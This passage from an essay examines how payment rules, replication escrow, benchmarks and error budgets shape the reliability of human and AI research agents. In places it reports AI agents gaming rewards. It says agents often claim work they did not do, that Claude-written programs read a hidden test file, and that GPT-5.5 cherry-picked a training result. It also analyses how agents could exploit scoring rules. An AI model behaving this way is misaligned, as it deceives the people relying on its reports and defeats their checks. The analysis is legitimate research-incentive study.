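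A Registered Report also protects bold projects, since a careful test of an unlikely idea is published whether or not the idea turns out to be right. But reviewers must first approve the plan, and they could reject unusual ideas, as they sometimes do with grant proposals.

The extra null results may not stop methods from getting worse if positive results still bring more prestige. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, by Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), explored this by extending the earlier simulation. Publishing more negative results reduced false discoveries in the literature but was less likely to improve the laboratories' methods. A funding lottery among all proposals that met a standard of rigor worked better, particularly when combined with publishing negative results, because it rewarded good methods directly.

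The best-known evidence on bold projects comes from biomedical funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds selected scientists for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly gives shorter grants for specific projects. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI scientists with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes and typically depended on NIH grants.

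HHMI funding raised a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. The scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers with less impact than their own least cited earlier work. The extra flops look like the result of taking more risks, but total output rose about as much, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share among the most cited 1% rose by about 40%.

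The main reason for doubt is that HHMI selects its scientists carefully and may recognize people who are about to do their best work. Matching scientists by their past records can't fully account for that. HHMI scientists also had generous funding, which might have helped even without any tolerance for failure. Azoulay and colleagues measured citations, which are weak evidence of whether a finding is true. Their study suggests that patient funding leads to more influential work, but it doesn't show whether that work was more or less reliable.

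### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

The studies so far concern people, but AI now writes papers and helps to review them. Liu and colleagues model how authors and reviewers might influence each other. Authors, human or AI, can write papers designed mainly for acceptance or take on exploratory work. Reviewers can check a paper carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. The table shows an author's average payoff per submission, which is the chance of acceptance minus an amount for the work required.

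| Type of paper | Careful reviewers | Superficial reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for acceptance | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Authors do better with exploratory work than with papers designed for acceptance as long as fewer than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Papers designed for acceptance take little effort to produce and add to reviewers' workload. So once more than half of authors write them, reviewers do better by reviewing superficially.

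The result is two stable outcomes. Either authors explore and reviewers check carefully, or authors write for acceptance and reviewers skim. Once a community has settled into either outcome, a single author or reviewer who behaves differently is worse off. Which outcome arises depends on where the community starts and how fast each side adapts. When both sides adapted at the same speed, 532 of the 1,681 starting points that Liu and colleagues tried led to careful review, and the rest led to skimming.

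Journals accept 65% of papers in both outcomes, so any damage would not show up in publication counts. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted paper of the second kind is worth 60% as much as an exploratory one, which makes the scientific value per submission 0.65 in the first outcome and 0.39 in the second. If they assume 120% instead, the second outcome is better.

Partial measures often fail to move a community out of the bad outcome. Suppose an institution funds careful audits of some papers while all the ordinary reviewers skim. Exploratory work becomes worthwhile only when fewer than a quarter of reviews are superficial, so the audits must cover more than 75% of papers. Rewarding reviewers for careful work can also succeed, and the reward can stop once enough researchers and reviewers have changed their behavior. In one simulation run, the reward had to last for 43 units of time,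 which do not correspond to months or years.

Liu and colleagues chose all of these numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from real conferences, so the 75% figure is no guide to how many papers a conference should audit. The model does show that two stable outcomes are possible when each side's shortcuts make the other's more rewarding. If either link is missing, the bad outcome disappears in their tests. Making claims easier to check would be an obvious way to break the second link, because extra submissions would no longer overwhelm the reviewers.

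### Where agents differ from scientists

The fear of losing a livelihood, which drives Gross and Bergstrom's result, doesn't apply to an agent. A developer who runs a thousand bold projects can tolerate 800 failures, and training usually aims for the highest average reward. In the invented example, an agent would switch to the bold project once the reward for success was 4.5 times that of a safe one, well below the 10 times it is worth. Agents should therefore need smaller rewards for boldness than people do. They may still be cautious for other reasons, such as learning from the writing of cautious scientists. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied quickly gave up their boldest targets.

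A funder can hardly tell a lazy scientist from an unlucky one, but a developer can count an agent's experiments and read its code. This makes it more practical to reward a well-run study that found nothing. The developer needs to rely on records of the work rather than the agent's own summary, because agents often claim work they did not do.

Reputation is harder to compare between scientists and agents. A scientist's name stays attached to a false claim for decades, and fear of embarrassment probably restrains some people even though citations hardly fall. An agent in training usually loses nothing after an episode ends. A developer could keep a permanent record of how each agent's claims turned out, but the record would affect behavior only if it fed into later training or decisions about which agents to use.

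The largest difference for AI agents may be the cost of an attempt. A laboratory that studies people might finish a few experiments a year, whereas TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts at a problem for about $500. Cheap attempts favor quantity over quality. In the model by Liu and colleagues, careful review gives exploratory work a payoff of 0.45 and writing for acceptance a payoff of 0.35. But if authors who write for acceptance can submit two papers for every exploratory one, their payoff rises to 0.70, and careful review alone no longer makes exploration the better choice. Computational research is also cheaper to replicate, so a developer could require replication far more often than psychologists do. Experiments on cells or patients remain slow and expensive, however many hypotheses an agent can generate.

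Agents also adapt much faster than human scientists. Bad methods spread through human science over generations of students, which gives critics time to notice. A training run can reinforce a bad habit over thousands of attempts within days, and every copy of the trained model will share it. But a developer who notices the problem can restore an earlier version of the model and change the reward the same week. Psychologists could not reverse their habits this way, and their studies were about as underpowered in 2011 as in 1962, when Jacob Cohen first warned them about the problem.

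## Payment rules compared on one set of claims

Suppose three research agents each make 100 independent claims, and a panel sets the baseline probabilities.

- The timid agent makes claims that the panel already puts at 90%. It has nothing to add and also says 90%, and 90 of its claims are true.
- The informed agent makes claims that the panel puts at 5%. Its evidence raises them to 60%, it says so, and 60 are true.
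- The gambler makes claims that the panel puts at 1%. It has no evidence but announces 60% anyway, and on average one claim is true.

The agents could be paid under any of five rules. The novelty fee pays 1 for every claim with a baseline below 10%, whether or not the claim is true. The surprise bonus pays −ln *b* for a confirmed claim with baseline *b*. The Brier score is 1 minus the squared error here, so that higher is better. The fourth rule pays the log score relative to the baseline, and the fifth pays the surprise bonus but deducts 1 for each refuted claim.

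The table shows the average pay per claim when the verifier makes no errors, with the total for 100 claims in brackets. The rules use different units, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Rule | Timid | Informed | Gambler | Best paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty fee | 0 (0) | 1 (100) | 1 (100) | Informed and gambler |
| Surprise bonus | 0.09 (9) | 1.80 (180) | 0.05 (5) | Informed |
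| Brier score | 0.91 (91) | 0.76 (76) | 0.64 (64) | Timid |
| Log score relative to baseline | 0 (0) | 1.14 (114) | −0.86 (−86) | Informed |
| Surprise bonus with penalty | −0.01 (−1) | 1.40 (140) | −0.94 (−94) | Informed |

The novelty fee is the worst of the five rules. The gambler earns as much per claim as the informed agent, and would earn more in practice because it doesn't have to run experiments. The Brier score has the opposite fault of ranking the timid agent first, even though that agent tells no one anything new. The gambler could overtake the timid agent, with a score of 0.99, by giving its wild claims a 1% chance of being true.

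The log score and the penalized bonus rank the agents in the same order, but only the log score discourages exaggeration. The informed agent earns a penalized bonus of 1.40 whatever probability it states. With a baseline of 5%, the penalized bonus also makes any claim that is more than 25% likely profitable to announce, so most of an agent's announcements could be false.

Luck matters less over 100 claims than over one. On a single claim under the log rule, the gambler has a 1% chance of scoring 4.1 nats, while the informed agent can score at most 2.5. Over 100 claims, the informed agent's total will usually be between about 80 and 150 nats, and the gambler's between about −91 and −76.

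### The same claims with a noisy verifier

Now suppose the verifier, like the gout-drug assay, passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. For the Brier and log scores, the panel and the agents then forecast whether each claim will pass the test rather than whether it is true. A claim with a 60% chance of being true has a 50% chance of passing, so the informed agent and the gambler both report 50%.

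| Rule | Timid | Informed | Gambler | Best paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty fee | 0 (0) | 1 (100) | 1 (100) | Informed and gambler |
| Surprise bonus | 0.08 (8) | 1.50 (150) | 0.26 (26) | Informed |
| Brier score | 0.80 (80) | 0.75 (75) | 0.75 (75) | Timid |
| Log score relative to baseline | 0 (0) | 0.57 (57) | −0.47 (−47) | Informed |
| Surprise bonus with penalty | −0.20 (−20) | 1.00 (100) | −0.68 (−68) | Informed |

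The gambler's surprise bonus is now more than five times as large, and about five of the six claims that earn it are false. The informed agent still earns more per claim, but the gambler would overtake it in total by making about 570 claims for every 100 the informed agent makes. Under the Brier score the two agents tie, because a forecast of 50% loses 0.25 whatever the outcome.

A verifier that misses many true claims does more damage under the penalized bonus than under the log score. If the verifier passed only 30% of true claims, the informed agent would lose 0.20 per claim under the penalized bonus and would do better to stay silent. Under the log score, the agent would still earn 0.11 per claim, because both the panel and the agent would allow for the verifier's weakness. The log score is therefore the best of the five rules here, provided that the panel knows roughly how often the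 verifier errs.

### Holding payment until someone replicates the claim

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, proposes a market in which AI agents trade ideas, data and laboratory time. When a finding starts to earn royalties, an automated contract would hold some of them in escrow. The market would offer an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the experiment, and the contract would release the escrowed share only if the result held up. Proposals that challenge a scientific consensus could earn a novelty premium, but only after experiments had confirmed them.

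Escrow alone works like the surprise bonus without a penalty, so a gambler would be willing to wait for the results. If only half the royalties went into escrow, the agent would keep the other half as a novelty fee even after a failed replication.

A penalty would require the agent's owner to put down a deposit and lose it if the claim failed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar deposit as part of a plan to pay for negative results, which would otherwise go unshared. Because an agent could run thousands of pointless experiments to collect the fees, its owner would lose the deposit if an audit found that the results were faked or mass-produced. They acknowledge that this favors rich institutions, which can afford to lock up money for longer.

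An auditor might also collude with a claimant to pass a false finding and split the escrow. The proposed defenses are to assign auditors at random, hide the claimant's identity and the other auditors' work, and have each auditor commit to a sealed verdict before any are revealed. Colluders would lose their deposits and their right to take part.

Suppose the escrow holds 100 and the claimant offers a dishonest auditor half. The auditor would gain 50, so the risk of losing a deposit of 500 would be a deterrent if the chance of being caught were above 10%. Now suppose 2 of 20 auditors are corrupt. If the market drew one auditor for a false claim, the chance of drawing a corrupt one would be 10%. If it drew two, the chance that both were corrupt would be only about 0.5%. The protection from drawing a second auditor disappears if the auditors are copies of one model, because they share the same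 mistakes.

The bounty can also bias the auditor. An auditor paid only for refuting claims has a reason to run a sloppy replication, and one paid only for confirming them has a reason to be lenient. A flat fee removes both biases but gives the auditor little reason to work hard. The market could include some claims already known to be true or false, and pay auditors according to how often they judge those correctly.

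A contract also can't verify what happens in a laboratory. Tomašev and colleagues suggest instruments that cryptographically sign their measurements, which would make it harder to invent data. Someone would still have to check that the right sample was in the machine. The whole scheme is still a proposal, supported by argument but not by a trial or simulation.

### Limiting the credit for extra claims

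A simpler defense against agents that make long-shot claims is to stop rewarding agents for the number of claims they make. *TruthInsightBench*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), does this across 40 open-ended research tasks. An agent gets a dataset and a neutral goal, and an AI judge scores each claim in its report out of 100. Novelty is worth 10 points, and robustness and controls are worth 15 each.

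The task score is 60% of the best claim's score plus 20% of the second best's. Up to four claims that score at least 40 earn a bonus of 10 points in total, and matching the hidden findings of the original study can add another 10. The agent loses 5 points for each claim that its own results clearly contradict, up to 10 points.

Leaving aside the hidden findings, an agent with one claim worth 80 gets 52 points (48 plus a bonus of 4). An agent with ten claims worth 45 each gets 46 (27 plus 9 plus 10). If the benchmark added up the claims' scores instead, the second agent would win 450 to 80.

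Under this cap, an agent faces no further penalty after two contradicted claims. The cap also doesn't stop an agent from submitting many claims in case the judge overrates one. If an agent's claims are all equally good but the judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 5 points, submitting 20 claims instead of 2 raises the expected score by about 6 points, even without the bonus.

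Rewarding only the best claim would do more harm under the log score. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the gambler's 100 claims is true. If only its best result counted, the gambler would expect about 2.3 nats with a perfect verifier, nearly as much as the informed agent's 2.5. A developer should instead limit how many claims an agent can submit and score all of them, including the failures, so that the agent has a reason to choose its claims carefully.

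In *TruthInsightBench*, four coding agents running on the same mid-range model scored between 58.4 and 60.3. They earned 83–87% of the available points for novelty but only 11–16% for controls and 9–14% for robustness. If a trained agent had the same profile, a larger reward for novelty would mostly go to something it already did well. A single AI model judged the agents, and nobody had yet compared its scores with those of human experts.

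The cap was used to measure the agents, but the results don't show whether it would change their behavior, because the agents never saw the scoring rule and were not trained on it.

### An error budget for many hypotheses

An agent that tests thousands of hypotheses will find many false ones significant. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software that limits this by giving the agent an error budget. The software is meant to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

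The software uses the LORD method. With a target of 5%, the agent starts with a budget of 0.005, and each discovery adds 0.045. LORD spreads each amount over later tests, with 5.4% for the next test, 1.2% for the second, 1.0% for the third, and so on. Sargsyan illustrates the method with five possible improvements to a machine-learning model.

| Test | *p*-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
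| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first threshold is 5.4% of 0.005. The first discovery adds 5.4% of 0.045 to the second threshold, raising it to 0.00247. Test 2 passes the usual threshold of 0.05 but fails this one. The third threshold is lower because the first discovery is now two tests back.

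In Sargsyan's simulation, 200 of 2,000 hypotheses were true. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, 41% of the reported discoveries were false, and the tests found 64% of the real effects. With LORD, 1.1% of the reported discoveries were false, and the tests found 29% of the real effects. Using LORD instead of the fixed threshold would therefore avoid about 90 false discoveries but miss about 70 more real effects. A developer looking for leads to test again might prefer the fixed threshold, but one publishing final results would not.

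The agent can't skip the accounting, because the program that runs each test also sets the threshold and updates the budget. But the budget is useless if the *p*-values are wrong. In a case study on a wine dataset, a flawed test treated overlapping samples as independent and gave *p*-values below 0.0001 for three of five changes, low enough to pass even LORD's thresholds. A valid test found no significant improvement.

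The agent must also not see the data used for the final test. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write programs that maximized accuracy on that data, and told it to load any data it could find. All 99 working programs read the hidden file when only the instructions protected it. None could do so inside a sandbox that removed the file. The main system doesn't yet use the sandbox, which is a separate component.

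Even a correct budget can be gamed, because it counts trivial discoveries the same as important ones. If an agent's first ten tests all confirm obvious facts, its threshold for the eleventh is about 0.005, compared with about 0.00002 if all ten fail. An agent could therefore confirm obvious facts to get a looser threshold for its long shots. A report with 95 obvious truths and 5 surprising findings also meets the 5% target even if all 5 surprising findings are false. A developer who pays for surprising findings should keep a separate budget for bold claims.

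LORD's guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent, which is why Sargsyan gives each hypothesis its own slice of the final data. The slices get smaller as the agent tests more ideas. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) develops methods that work under any dependence between the tests. These methods build on a rule called e-LOND, which measures evidence with an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. If a developer using e-LOND splits a 5% error budget evenly over 100 hypotheses, the first discovery needs an e-value of 2,000, the second needs 1,000 and the tenth needs 200.

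Xu and colleagues prove that their improved rules reject every hypothesis the older rules reject, and sometimes more. The evidence for error budgets, which includes proofs, simulations and small case studies, is much stronger than the evidence for escrow. But nobody in these studies tested whether an agent rewarded for its discoveries would learn to exploit the budget.

### Who would do the replications?

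If every replication cost $20,000, as the gout-drug assay did, checking 100 claims from either agent would cost $2 million. If the replications were perfect, a funder would spend about $33,000 per true claim from the informed agent and $2 million to find the gambler's one true claim. A funder therefore needs to discourage bad claims before paying to test them.

Computational research is much cheaper to check. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday to repeat published experiments. Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, which writes most of the code. Its 310 tasks come from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one figure removed and has to recreate the figure by running the experiment, usually at a smaller scale.

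Each attempt has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200, a data-center chip. If the whole chip cost $3 an hour, each attempt would cost about 43 cents, not counting the use of GPT-5.5. Human judgment is far more expensive. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 to rank one set of three or six attempts.

An AI judge with a separate checklist for each task scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which Faraday had trained on. Faraday also beat both models on 60% of the tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. Its average score on those tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

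Some of the improvement was in scientific care. One task was to train a network to produce precisely timed signals. When training failed, Faraday's coding assistant tried to build the network by hand. Faraday stopped the assistant and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5 working alone pushed the network toward the expected behavior, then picked a version that showed that behavior.

However, these scores don't show that Faraday could serve as an auditor. An auditor has to tell true findings from false ones, and Falck and colleagues didn't test that. They report that Faraday failed to reproduce several results they believe are sound, and they warn against treating its failures as evidence of problems in the original work. Nobody has measured how often it would pass a false result.

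The training reward could even make the auditor lenient. Two of the five parts of the score measure how closely the new figure matches the original and how well the replication supports the paper's claim, so an auditor that honestly found a famous result to be false might lose points. The agents in the reproduction study by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues showed a related weakness when they filled gaps with the published numbers. Training should include false papers and reward the auditor for rejecting them.

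The checklist judge is also imperfect. On tasks chosen because two AI judges disagreed, its rankings correlated at only 0.19 with those of human experts. The experts' agreement with one another was also low, at 0.30. In a separate comparison, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the judge had already given Faraday a large lead in these cases.

Scaling down can also miss effects that appear only in large models. In a small trial of eight full-scale replications, Faraday beat Claude on five. The trial allowed up to eight hours on eight newer chips per figure, or 64 chip-hours, about 450 times as many as in the ordinary tasks. A market could use small-scale replications to decide which claims deserve full-scale ones, but it would be risky to take away an agent's deposit because a small-scale one failed.

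Experiments on cells, materials or patients need laboratories. Google DeepMind suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space and equipment time, and that governments invest in automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of such laboratories. Google DeepMind also pays independent scientists to test hypotheses generated with its agents. These tests are useful, but the company has an interest in the results, so a payment scheme would need someone else to choose who repeats the experiments. Automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

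### Slow fields and claims that nobody can repeat

Waiting for a replication before paying makes slow research less profitable. At a discount rate of 7%, a payment of $100 is worth about $93 today if it arrives in a year and about $51 if it arrives in ten. The owner of an agent would therefore favor questions with quick answers, even if the slow ones were equally valuable. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a drought-resistant crop, which farmers would have to grow through one or more seasons in different climates. Treatments for chronic diseases can take years to evaluate.

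Their suggested remedy is an impact certificate, a share in any reward that a discovery earns later. The laboratory could sell the certificate at once to pay for its next project, and the buyer would take the risk that the discovery proves worthless. This would give buyers a reason to examine the evidence, but agents might produce many speculative ideas in the hope of a future payment. This proposal, too, is supported only by argument, and it would require someone to measure each discovery's eventual impact, which Tomašev and colleagues concede no objective method can do.

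Certificates would pay the owner sooner but wouldn't help train the agent, which needs a reward before training ends. A developer could base the agent's reward on a panel's forecast of the replication instead, and pay the panel when the result arrived. The agent would learn to persuade the panel, so the forecasts would have to be accurate. In the SCORE project, predictions of which findings would replicate were only weakly related to the results. Another option is to train the agent in fields where results come quickly and use it in slower ones, but the confidence experiments suggest that calibration carries over only partly to new kinds of question.

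Some claims can never be replicated, because the event happened only once or the experiment needs a unique facility. An escrow contract must specify what happens to the money in these cases. Releasing it after a deadline rewards agents for making claims that nobody can check, while withholding it forever leaves owners with no reason to let agents study such questions.

A funder could instead pay for the quality of the plan and the data, whatever the result, much as a Registered Report is guaranteed publication whatever it finds. Auditors could also check part of the claim. Suppose an agent claims that a bank failed because of one kind of loan. Nobody can repeat the failure, but an auditor can rerun the analysis, which would reveal coding errors and invented data. The explanation may also imply that other banks with many such loans are more likely to fail, and the agent can state the probability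 that each one will. The funder can use the log score to reward those forecasts as the results come in. If an explanation makes no checkable predictions, the funder can pay for the work but has no sound basis for paying a bonus for surprise.
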